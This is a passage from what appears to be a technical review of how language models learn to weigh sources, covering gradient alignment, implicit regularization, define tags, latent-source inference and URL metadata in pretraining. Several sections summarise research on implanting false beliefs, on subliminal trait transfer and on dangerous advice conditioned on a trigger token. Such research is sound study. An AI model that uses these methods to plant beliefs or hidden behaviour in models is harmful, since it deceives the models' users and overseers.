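The second piece measures how much the minibatch gradients differ from one another. When the dataset is much larger than a batch, the expected size of this piece is proportional to η/B, where B is the number of examples in a batch. Increasing B from 32 to 256 with η fixed makes it eight times smaller, and it is zero when one batch contains the full dataset.

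Krasheninnikov and colleagues base their argument on this term. For two minibatches with gradients g₁ and g₂, it involves the squared distance between the gradients, which is ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² − 2(g₁ · g₂). If the gradients' lengths are fixed, a smaller distance means a larger inner product. They therefore expected small batches to align gradients more than large ones.

The condition about fixed lengths matters because the penalty also directly favors shorter gradients. The other piece works against alignment, since ‖ḡ‖² grows when minibatch gradients point in similar directions. For two minibatches, the inner products in the two pieces cancel exactly, leaving only the squared lengths. So SGD does not inherently favor aligned minibatch gradients more than infinitely small steps would. The algebra does imply that, at the same learning rate and with gradients of the same length, a smaller batch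 favors alignment more than a larger one does.

To test the penalty's effect, Smith and colleagues trained an image classifier with a learning rate too small to produce much of it, then added the penalty to the loss explicitly. Accuracy on new images rose, and the best strength for the explicit penalty was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without it. But their proof assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per pass is small, which they call an extreme approximation. The proof also breaks down at learning rates large enough to make training unstable.

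### Gradients measured before the new definitions

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for alignment directly. After stage 1, before the model had trained on any stage 2 definitions, they computed the gradient of each of those definitions and of the questions about the same person. For each definition and question, they joined the gradients for all the model's parameters into one vector. They then compared each definition's vector with that of each of its questions, and averaged the results over people and ten runs.

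Both the cosine and the inner product were higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The paper plots the values without listing them, so the 0.3 and 0.1 in the example above are only illustrations. The result shows that updates on the two kinds of definition would have had different effects even before the model had stored any of the definitions.

On a third measure, the squared distance between the gradients, the reliable tag had no advantage and may have done slightly worse. This is awkward for the explanation because squared distance is the quantity that connects alignment to the penalty from small batches. The researchers attribute the result to length, because definitions with the reliable tag had longer gradients, and two long vectors can be far apart even when the angle between them is small. That is reasonable, but it means that the condition of equal lengths did not hold. For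 the definitions and questions used in stage 1, the reliable tag did better on all three measures over five runs.

The gradients of the stage 2 questions also appeared longer for people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. This is odd, because nothing in the questions distinguishes the two groups, and the researchers assigned people to them at random. Any difference would have to come from chance or some feature of the measurement. The cosine does not depend on length, so it is the safer of the two favorable results.

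The researchers wanted to compare all pairs of examples, but gradients of models with over a billion parameters are so large that only a few fit in a processor's memory at once. They compared each definition only with questions about the same alias, which leaves out a useful control. If Darwin's definition were equally aligned with questions about Marie Curie's alias, the higher cosine would reflect something general, such as the format of the answers, rather than a link between zamqo and Darwin.

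### The effect of batch size

If small batches produce the alignment, larger ones should weaken implicit meta-learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by training the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on all the data in one stage until it stopped improving. As batches grew, the gap between the tags shrank, and with the full dataset in a single batch it practically disappeared.

The result is in the direction the explanation predicts, but besides changing the penalty, full-batch training lowered the model's general performance on the questions. A model that has learned less about which aliases stand for whom should treat the tags less differently, whatever the mechanism. The trend across batch sizes, with five runs at each size, also showed signs of reversing at 32, where the penalty should be stronger than at any larger size.

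A better comparison would hold the ratio η/B constant. Smith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with different batch sizes reached similar accuracy if the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size, up to a limit. If the penalty causes the tag effect, the same scaling should restore much of the effect at moderately large batch sizes. If the effect still fades, some other property of large batches is causing it to fade.

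### The optimizer was not plain gradient descent

The derivations above assume that each step goes straight down the gradient. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mainly used Adafactor, with a version of Adam for their image experiment. Both are adaptive optimizers, which divide each entry of the gradient by an estimate of its recent typical size, so a parameter with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients.

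Rescaling changes even the basic formula, because the effect on the question then depends on the inner product of *q* with the rescaled *d*, which can differ in sign from the ordinary inner product. Suppose a model has two parameters, *d* is (1, 0.01) and *q* is (0.1, −5). The ordinary inner product is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so a plain step on the definition would slightly help with the question. If the optimizer rescales *d* to (1, 1), the inner product is −4.9, and a step on the same definition would hurt. The published cosines are for gradients without this rescaling, so they at best approximate what the optimizer did.

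The implicit penalty changes too. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, repeated the analysis for Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. Two settings, β and ρ, control how long these averages last. When the full dataset is in each batch, the loss acquires an extra term of approximately

(η/2) [(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] ‖ḡ‖₁

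where ‖ḡ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With the common settings β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999, so the term is negative. Plain gradient descent favors small gradients, while Adam with these settings resists making them smaller. The same holds for RMSProp, a related method with no running average of the gradients themselves.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, found that noise from small batches adds terms that can offset the negative term, with a strength that depends on the batch size and on both settings. An adaptive optimizer could therefore still produce an effect that fades as batches grow. But the quantity involved is a sum of absolute values, and the paper does not connect it to aligned gradients. The proofs are also for Adam, and the paper mentions Adafactor only as a variant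 of Adam.

### Causal tests on subliminal learning

The most relevant recent experiments are on subliminal learning, in which a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's output picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the output seems unrelated to that trait. As in the tag experiment, training on one kind of example changes behavior on another.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the teacher's initial parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

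At each step the researchers compared the student's training gradient with the gradient that would have taught it digits. The inner product was positive in 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075, so the two gradients were within half a degree of perpendicular. They then repeated the training, subtracting the part of the training gradient that pointed along the digit gradient whenever the inner product was positive. Accuracy on digits fell to 10%, but the student learned to match the extra outputs as well as before. A tiny alignment can therefore have a large effect if it persists over many steps. A method that only weakened the alignment early in training left accuracy at 49%.

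This is good evidence that alignment carried the trait, and because the student was trained with Adam, the idea is useful beyond plain gradient descent. But the first formula in this section already implies part of the result, since a plain step along a gradient with the shared part removed cannot, to a first approximation, improve digit recognition. The experiment also shows that no other mechanism compensated for the removal. It provides little evidence about whether small batches produce alignment, because in the existing theory of subliminal learning, the alignment comes from the initial parameters that teacher and student share.

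*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the choice of optimizer affected whether a trait transferred in three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Training with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam transferred the trait reliably, while plain SGD did not, even though it reached a similarly low loss. The effect also appeared only when the researchers restricted training to a small set of added parameters. If implicit meta-learning behaved the same way, an explanation based on the penalty in plain SGD would be wrong, however well it fits the batch-size results. No published study seems to have run the tag experiment with both kinds of optimizer.

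### Separating cause from description

To a first approximation, the inner product of the gradients for a definition and a question measures how much a training step on the definition will improve performance on the question. Any account in which stage 1 changes what the model learns from new definitions therefore implies that the gradients will differ by tag, including the rival account, in which the model infers what kind of source produced a text. The measured cosines therefore can't decide between that account and the gradient alignment hypothesis. The two differ in where they claim the alignment comes from, so testing the gradient alignment hypothesis would require an experiment that changes its proposed cause while leaving the rest of training alone.

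In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) trained networks with large batches and added a penalty on gradient length, averaged over small subsets of each batch. This recovered the accuracy on new data that small batches normally give, while penalties based on how sensitive the network's outputs were did not.

The same could be done in stage 1 of the tag experiment, using plain SGD if the effect appears with it. One group of models would train with small batches, another with large batches, and a third with large batches plus the explicit penalty. The researchers would compare models that answered the held-back stage 1 questions equally well, so that lower general performance could not explain a difference between groups. If the gap between the tags disappeared in the second group and returned in the third, the penalty would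 be a cause. If all three groups had the same gap once their performance matched, the batch-size result would have been a side effect of poor learning. Smith and colleagues estimate that such a penalty adds five to ten times the computation of normal training, so a six-hour run would take a few days at most.

A second experiment would adapt the subtraction method to stage 2. It would remove the part of each definition's gradient that aligns with the six factual questions, then ask the model who the alias stands for. The formula does not guarantee the outcome of this test, so it would be more informative than testing on the same questions used for the subtraction, which would prove little for the reason given above. As a control, the researchers could remove alignment with questions about other people's aliases.

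Either experiment should start from several versions of the model saved at different points in pretraining, because the presence or absence of a gap between the tags in a single version could be an accident of when its developers saved it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes identical fine-tuning runs on such versions. Whether a model could name a disguised city after training on statements about its location varied between versions. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some versions more misaligned in other situations and made others slightly safer.

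## The explanation by inference about hidden sources

The gradient alignment hypothesis concerns how training steps affect one another, but it doesn't explain what a define tag comes to represent inside the model. The latent-source inference hypothesis addresses this by proposing that a model infers what kind of source produced a text and uses this to predict or weigh the text's claims. The source is "latent", or hidden, because the training data doesn't label it, so the model has to infer it from cues such as style, vocabulary, a masthead or a define tag.

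### A corpus as a mixture of sources

Suppose every document comes from one of several types of source, such as encyclopedias or conspiracy forums. If *c* is the text so far, *w* is a possible next token and *z* is a type of source, then

P(w | c) = Σ P(z | c) × P(w | c, z)

where the sum runs over all the types. P(z | c) is the probability that a source of type *z* wrote the text so far, and P(w | c, z) is the probability that such a source would continue with *w*.

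For example, the opening of a web page might make the page 80% likely to be from an encyclopedia and 20% likely to be from a conspiracy forum. If encyclopedias follow "The moon landings were" with "faked" 0.1% of the time and forums do so 60% of the time, the model should give "faked" a probability of about 12%. If a further sentence makes the forum 95% likely, the probability of "faked" rises to about 57%. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, and only its estimate of the source has changed.

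Next-token training rewards this kind of inference when true claims tend to appear together and false claims do too. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculate the reward for texts that make two claims, such as a city's country and a politician's nationality. With probability ρ, both claims are correct, and otherwise the text fills in both answers at random. A model that knows the correct answers can check the first claim and adjust its confidence about the second. When there are very many possible answers, this lowers the loss on the second answer by

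−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 when half the texts are truthful, 0.50 when 80% are, and zero when all are.

False claims cluster in real text, but only weakly. In a collection of annotated news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that 2.09% of event mentions had the label "certainly false". Two mentions from the same article both had this label about twice as often as they would by chance. The label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so it is only a rough measure of false claims by the author.

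Ravfogel and colleagues found that, during training, their small models first stored individual facts and only later separated true contexts from false ones. "True" means frequent in the training data, so reliability here means agreement with the corpus. In the simplest version, the separation emerged even when every training text was truthful. Finding a signal for truth inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the model learned it from sources of mixed quality.

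### The persona hypothesis

A source that is right about vaccines may never have written about tax law, so a model needs some link between sources to apply that record to tax law. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the link is a persona, a group of sources with shared features. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, have similar styles and agree on many facts. If truthful sources resemble one another in such ways, a model can recognize the group and predict what its members would say on other subjects. By "truthful", the paper means consistent with what most experts accept.

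They first looked for signs of a persona in Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, peaked at about 65%, above random guessing. Since Alpaca had not yet answered, the probe must have picked up something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it. It could have detected a persona, but it could also have detected how difficult the question was for Alpaca. The probe did better than guessing in five of the six largest topic categories, so differences between topics can't fully explain its performance.

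Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer data didn't raise the share, so practice with the format doesn't explain the rise.

The evidence is weaker outside TruthfulQA. On 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions, fine-tuning on truthful answers raised Alpaca's score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may partly have learned to say no.

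A better-controlled test used arithmetic. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on equations that each began with a token naming the source. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful source would usually give 5 for 3 and 2, and an untruthful one would give 1.

In one dataset, two sources were mostly right about all four operators and a third was mostly wrong about all of them. In the other dataset, each of the three was right about only two operators, with little overlap. Both datasets also included four sources that used only three of the operators. The experiment tested what the model would predict for each of these sources on the operator it hadn't used.

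With the first dataset, the model predicted true answers for the source with the best record and false answers for the one with the worst. With the second, its predictions followed no clear pattern. It predicted false answers for the source with the best record, apparently because the most similar source in the training data was wrong about that operator. A good record helped the model predict a source's other claims only when the data contained a group of sources that were truthful across subjects.

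In the model trained on the first dataset, probes could recover both the true and the false answer before the model answered, whichever source the equation named. The model seems to have computed both answers and then chosen one according to the source. Models trained on web text have a harder task, since that text seldom identifies its source with a single token and truthful sources don't agree on everything.

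### One good source against several poor ones

In principle, a model that has inferred how reliable its sources are can weigh them when they conflict. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, that start out equally likely. A source that is right 90% of the time says A, three sources that are each right 60% of the time say B, and all four err independently.

The better source is nine times as likely to say A when A is true as when B is true, because 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each poorer source is 1.5 times as likely to say B when B is true as when A is true, because 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of A are

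9 / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 2.7

which is a probability of about 73%. With five poorer sources, A is still slightly ahead at 54%. A sixth lowers it to 44%, so B becomes more likely.

But if the poorer sources all copied one text, the copies add no information and count as a single source. The odds for A are then 9/1.5 = 6, so the probability of A stays at about 86% whether there are three copies or 300.

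The cues to a source's identity matter just as much. If a model can't tell whether the document that says A comes from a 90% source or a 60% source, and considers them equally likely, the document has a 75% chance of being right. Its odds of being right are then 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and if three independent 60% sources contradict it, the probability of A falls to 47%.

But next-token training only teaches a model to predict what the current document will say. If A has a 73% chance of being true, another source that is right 90% of the time has a 68% chance of stating A, and one that is right 60% of the time has a 55% chance. A model could predict both documents well and still have no fixed way of answering a question that comes without a source. The example also assumes that the model has learned how often each source is right, which the corpus doesn't directly show.

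### Two accounts of the define tags

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two related explanations for the results of their tag experiment. One is that the tags acquire meanings in stage 1, where the reliable tag, "kdrowp", comes to mean something like "is", and the unreliable tag, "ujmeix", something like "is not". In stage 2, the model in effect trains on "zamqo is Charles Darwin" and "bivre is not Marie Curie", so it later connects zamqo with Darwin more readily than bivre with Curie.

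They call this an insightful interpretation but not a principled explanation, because it would not have been enough to predict the result. Even the words "is" and "is not" didn't reproduce the full effect. Fine-tuned models also often learn claims that their training documents deny, so a tag that meant "is not" might not stop a model from learning the claim that followed.

The other explanation, selective retrieval, is that the difference arises when the model answers questions. The model stores all the stage 1 definitions, but slightly differently depending on their tags. Answering questions in stage 1 teaches it to retrieve only definitions with the reliable tag, since the others lead to wrong answers. In stage 2, it stores each new definition in much the same way as earlier ones with the same tag, so it again retrieves only those with the reliable tag. The arithmetic model that computed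 two answers and chose one shows that a network can learn to do something similar.

To test selective retrieval, the researchers gave models questions about stage 1 aliases and trained a linear probe to identify the tag in each alias's definition. They tested the probe on aliases it hadn't been trained on, so it could not succeed by memorizing them. Guessing would have scored 50%. The probe failed when the definitions had the usual order of tag, alias and name, as in "kdrowp xohtu Cleopatra". It couldn't even detect whether an alias had a definition. The probe succeeded when the alias came first, as in "xohtu kdrowp Cleopatra".

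The reversal curse probably explains the difference, since only the second order trains the model to produce the tag from the alias.

The effect on the naming test appeared in both orders, so it can't depend on the model recalling the tag in a form that a linear probe can read. The failed probe also makes it unlikely that the model recalls whether a definition was right, since the tags perfectly matched the definitions' correctness in stage 1.

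Another version of the selective retrieval explanation could still be correct. The model might encode the tag in a way that only a more complex classifier could detect. Or it might search only where it stores definitions with the reliable tag, and find nothing useful for other aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this plausible but can't explain why, in that case, the probe failed to distinguish aliases with a stored definition from those without one. The successful probe is also inconclusive, because information can be present in a model without affecting its answers. The researchers ran the probe before stage 2, so it provides only indirect evidence about the definitions that showed the main effect.

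### From a prediction to a lasting change

Inferring a source explains how a model predicts the rest of a text when the text so far contains cues to that source. The test questions in the tag experiment contain no tag, so any explanation must also account for how the tag's influence continues beyond the definition.

When a model trains on "ujmeix bivre Marie Curie", it may infer that the source is unreliable, but only the change in its parameters carries over to the next example. The loss rewards the model equally for predicting "Marie Curie" after "ujmeix bivre" whether it learns that bivre is Curie or that sources like ujmeix say so. In their July 2024 post, Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly object that the account based on meanings doesn't explain why a model would change how it updates instead of just using the meanings in context. Selective retrieval doesn't require a weaker update,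 but the update must still store definitions differently depending on their source.

One possible link is that the inferred source affects where an update has its effect. Consider a single layer that multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of parameters. After one gradient step on a definition, the layer's output for a later input *x*′ changes by

−η (x · x′) δ

where η is the learning rate and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on the definition. The change therefore depends on how much the two inputs overlap. Suppose the overlap between a definition and a later question is 0.6 with the reliable tag and 0.2 with the unreliable one. With the same δ, the step on the reliably tagged definition changes the output for the question three times as much.

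If stage 1 produced such a difference in overlap, the model's representation of the source would cause the gradient alignment, and the two explanations would be compatible. This is only a sketch, because a full model has many layers that change together. Nobody appears to have measured these overlaps in the tag experiment.

Some evidence suggests that a model's knowledge about a source can change its later learning. In an experiment from *Out-of-Context Abduction*, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Axolotl that uses words beginning with vowels. They then trained it on replies with a growing share of such words, without mentioning Axolotl. GPT-4o picked up the habit more strongly than a copy that had not seen the descriptions. It may have inferred that the replies were Axolotl's, but the descriptions could also have made the habit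 easier to learn without that inference. The experiment tested a writing habit, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions would change how much a model believes Axolotl's claims.

### Content learned behind a tag

Several groups have since deliberately trained models on content behind a marker and tested them without it. Slocum and colleagues put the same short marker before every synthetic document and excluded the marker from the loss, so the model was trained on text that followed the marker but not to produce the marker itself. This, together with ordinary web text in the training data, made the model much less likely to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. But the model still generally treated the claim as true when it was relevant. A marker can thus affect when a model mentions a claim without affecting whether the model treats the claim as true. But this marker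 carried no information about reliability, so it gave the model no reason to discount the documents.

Explicit warnings did little better. When Slocum and colleagues added a notice that each document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, belief fell only for the most implausible claims. They also trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model no longer held the claims. The researchers suggest that this training changed a part of the model used for role-play and left its ordinary answers alone, but they did not identify such a part. Putting the same instruction at the top of plain documents weakened belief but didn't prevent it.

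A simpler possibility is that the prompt had already supplied the false facts, so the model had little left to learn. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests a similar mechanism for unwanted behavior. If a prompt asks for the behavior during training, the model shows less of it once the prompt is removed. The prompt makes the model act more like the training data from the start, which leaves less for training to change, and it works only if its meaning fits the behavior. But this can't fully explain the results on facts, because some of the warnings that Slocum and colleagues put on documents also summarized the false claims, and those warnings had little effect on belief in plausible claims.

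A newly invented marker can work too if the model first learns what it means. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, denoted by a new token. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice, some of it in German or Shakespearean English, with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave dangerous advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model that had not seen the documents. The writing styles still carried over, so the model had not simply ignored everything it learned with the token present.

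The token's meaning mattered, but it wasn't the only factor. Documents in which the mode made an AI talk about baking also reduced misbehavior, though generally by less. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, without the token, dangerous advice still rose from 21% to 51%, as one would expect if the model infers its situation from a range of similar cues. However, the study concerns behavior, and a model might handle factual claims differently.

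Sutradhar and Roger worked with factual claims, but they put their marker around the false fact itself and followed it with a document that assumed the fact was true. After training on thousands of facts, the model acted on new facts inside the marker, without attributing them to the prompt, in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. It had learned a general meaning for the marker, roughly that its contents are true.

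Whether the model needed the marker to believe the facts it had trained on depended on the learning rate. At the lowest of three rates, it believed them only when the marker was in the prompt. At two and four times that rate, it also believed them without the marker, although belief with the marker was the same at all three rates. An account based only on inferring the source doesn't predict this difference, because the documents and cues were the same at every rate.

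### Where the predictions differ

The explanations make different predictions about several changes to the tag experiment:

| Change to the experiment | If the model infers hidden sources | If small batches align the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Train with larger batches but equal skill on the questions | The gap between tags stays about the same | The gap shrinks |
| Use a tag with no record in stage 2 | Trust falls between the two familiar tags | No clear prediction |
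| State in other documents that a new tag belongs to the reliable source | The model trusts the new tag | No benefit without useful definitions behind the new tag |
| Put the unreliable tag in the test question | The model repeats that source's claim more often | No clear prediction |
| Repeat a definition in many copies | Extra copies count for little | Each copy adds an update, with less effect as the loss falls |

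Existing results don't clearly favor either explanation. The batch-size result is ambiguous. The new tag outperformed the reliable one for unknown reasons, which counts somewhat against latent-source inference.

The experiment with a new tag that other documents describe as reliable would be especially informative, because the tag would never have appeared with a useful definition. A good result would therefore have to come from what the model had learned about the source. To show that this knowledge had changed what the model learned from the new definitions, the researchers would need to keep the description out of the prompt during both stage 2 and testing. Even then, small batches might have helped the model learn to distinguish sources, so it would be best to repeat the experiment at several batch sizes.

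## Web addresses as source labels in pretraining

Most of the tag experiments began with models already pretrained on unlabeled text. Developers normally discard web addresses and similar details before pretraining, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by their style, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out. Several groups have instead labeled each document's source from the start of training, usually with the address of the site that published it. They wanted to know whether the labels help a model learn more from the same mixed text.

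### Knowledge capacity and junk text

In an early study, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented biographies in place of web pages. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because they drew these details at random from fixed lists, they could calculate how much information a model would need to store. A university from a list of 300 takes log₂ 300 bits, or about 8.2, and a birth date from a list of 67,200 takes about 16. One person's details come to about 47 bits, plus a few for the name.

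Knowledge capacity is the number of bits a model has stored per parameter. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly two million people.

Allen-Zhu and Li then cut these biographies to one-eighth of the training text. The other seven-eighths, the "junk", described people from a separate pool of 100 million, so large that each person rarely appeared more than once or twice. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model's capacity for useful facts fell by as much as a factor of 20. Longer training recovered most of the loss, and after 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without junk.

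A much easier remedy was to start every useful biography with the same special token. At 100 exposures, this reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 exposures, capacity matched the level reached after 100 exposures without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia passage. They conclude that a model can learn on its own to identify sites rich in knowledge and prioritize learning from them.

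A "useful" fact here is one that comes up again later in training, so storing it lowers the loss. Junk facts seldom come up again. By this standard, a false rumor that recurs a hundred times is useful, and a product's correct serial number is junk if it appears only once. Everyone in both sets of biographies is invented, and neither set is more accurate than the other. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm.

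The result resembles the one with define tags, since in both cases a meaningless marker accompanied text worth learning. But Allen-Zhu and Li measured only what the model had stored by the end of training. The token may have made the model learn more from each marked biography, or kept the junk from overwriting what it had already learned.

### Adding addresses and then removing them

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, moved from invented biographies to real web text. Their method, MeCo, has two phases:

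1. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line that gives the site's domain name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss excludes this line.
2. For the last 10%, the documents have no addresses. Training otherwise continues as before, with the learning rate still on the same schedule.

The second phase prepares the model for ordinary use, since people rarely put a web address before a question. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with addresses until the end averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when the prompts had no address, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training and 56.7% for MeCo.

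The MeCo model trained on 160 billion tokens reached the same average score as a model trained the ordinary way on 240 billion. The paper's figure of a 33% reduction in data and computing time comes from this one comparison, at one model size. With equal amounts of data, MeCo's advantage was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

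Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of one ordinary run with different data, and the averages varied by about 0.1 points. Complete runs probably vary more, because these repeats shared the first nine-tenths of their training.

The labels worked just as well when they were meaningless. When the researchers replaced each domain name with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7%. A short description of the document's subject, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well, at 56.6%. Labels that gave only the ending of the domain name, such as "org", helped less, at 56.2%. Labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together, provided the groups are fairly small.

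Gao and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The model may learn which groups are useful and give them priority, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggest, or it may organize the corpus better without estimating each group's quality. The experiments don't distinguish between the two. The success of subject labels fits the second reason at least as well as the first, because a subject is at best a rough guide to reliability.

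Users can also put a web address in the prompt after training. On a set of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. Starting from Wikipedia's address also made the model's freely written text much less toxic.

Addresses that Gao and colleagues made up, such as www.factquizmaster.com, also helped, raising the average on the ten benchmarks from 56.7% to 57.2%. The model can't have learned how accurate these sites are, because they don't exist, so it must have responded to the words in the address, which suggest a quiz. The same could be true of Fact Monster, so we can't conclude that the model had learned that Fact Monster is more reliable than 4chan.

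### Long prompts and short prompts

Labels during training can also make a model worse at working without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of symbols. Each training string came from one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. The label revealed the first choice, the first three or all five. Half the strings had the label, and the other half had blank placeholders.

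After training, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a string, without a label, and checked whether its continuation produced a valid string. The results depended heavily on how much of the string the model could see:

| Choices revealed by the label in training | Valid strings, 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
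| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The labels hurt performance on short prompts far more than they helped on long ones. The most detailed label barely helped at any length, and at 50 symbols the model trained with it did slightly worse than the one trained without labels.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with the same kind of mixture formula as in latent-source inference, where a model infers the likely source of a text and then predicts how that source would continue. A label in the prompt makes the first step unnecessary, as Castillo, Liu and colleagues point out in *Steerable by Design* (2026). Training with labels therefore gives a model good practice at continuing text whose source is given, but less at inferring the source. Only a long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this. Consistent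 with this, when Higuchi and colleagues tried to read the grammar from the models' internal activity after five symbols, their accuracy was little better than chance for the models trained with the two more detailed labels.

On unlabeled strings, all four models had almost exactly the same next-token loss, even at the fifth symbol. This is hard to reconcile with this account, because a model that can't tell which grammar it is reading should predict the next symbol less well. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the gain in one step offsets the loss in the other, but the gain and loss would have to cancel almost perfectly at every measured position.

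Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar dependence on the prompt with real web text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and left the web address off a random tenth of the documents throughout training instead of removing all addresses at the end. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with web addresses averaged 47.8% on nine benchmarks, against 46.7% for ordinary training. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. This supports the explanation from the grammars only indirectly, because the examples lengthen the prompt but also show the model what kind of answer to give.

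The same team also tried MeCo and could not reproduce its benefit. Their MeCo model averaged 46.7% with the worked examples, the same as the model trained the ordinary way. They suggest that differences in the data, the models or the scoring could explain the different result.

### Which labels help and where they should stand

In this first study, the web address was the only label that sped up training. A model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion. Labels for quality or for topic and format made no clear difference, and adding either of them to the address canceled the benefit.

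A follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, changed part of this conclusion. The original quality scores were whole numbers, and after filtering only three values remained. When the researchers used the same scores to one decimal place, the labels helped. They also replaced a fixed list of topics and formats with free descriptions, and these helped too. The table gives average scores on the nine benchmarks for labels before and after the document:

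| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, three values | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |

A label after the document can't help a model predict the document, for the same reason that a define tag after the name couldn't affect the loss on the name. In this arrangement, the researchers trained the model to predict the label, which they suggest teaches it to summarize what it has read. The best labels in this position saved about 20% of the training tokens, compared with 40% for the best labels at the front. Most differences in the table are under one point, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

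The follow-up also tested parts of the web address separately. The domain name alone gave 47.2%, and the part after it, which often names the page's topic, gave 46.9%. Neither matched the full address. The opening "https://" did not improve the score, although it received much of the model's attention.

A full address often contains words from the page's title, which the model can copy when it predicts the text. This also lowers the training loss, but it has little to do with sources.

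The quality score records how educational a page appears to an automatic classifier, rather than how reliable it is. A clear, well-organized page with a wrong date could still score highly. Even labels with no information had some effect. When the researchers put the same five new tokens before nearly every document, the average rose to 47.1%. The model's attention to these tokens differed between high-quality and low-quality text, so it had apparently learned to use them.

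Labels may be most useful when a question has several correct answers. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles with the web address, country and continent at the top. They then asked each question, such as which agency publishes the census, about two countries and measured how often the model's preference shifted toward the right answer for both. Every prompt included the country and continent, even for models trained without labels. Training with labels raised the success rate from 21.4% to 24.1% at 3 billion parameters and from 6.0% to 7.8% at 1 billion.

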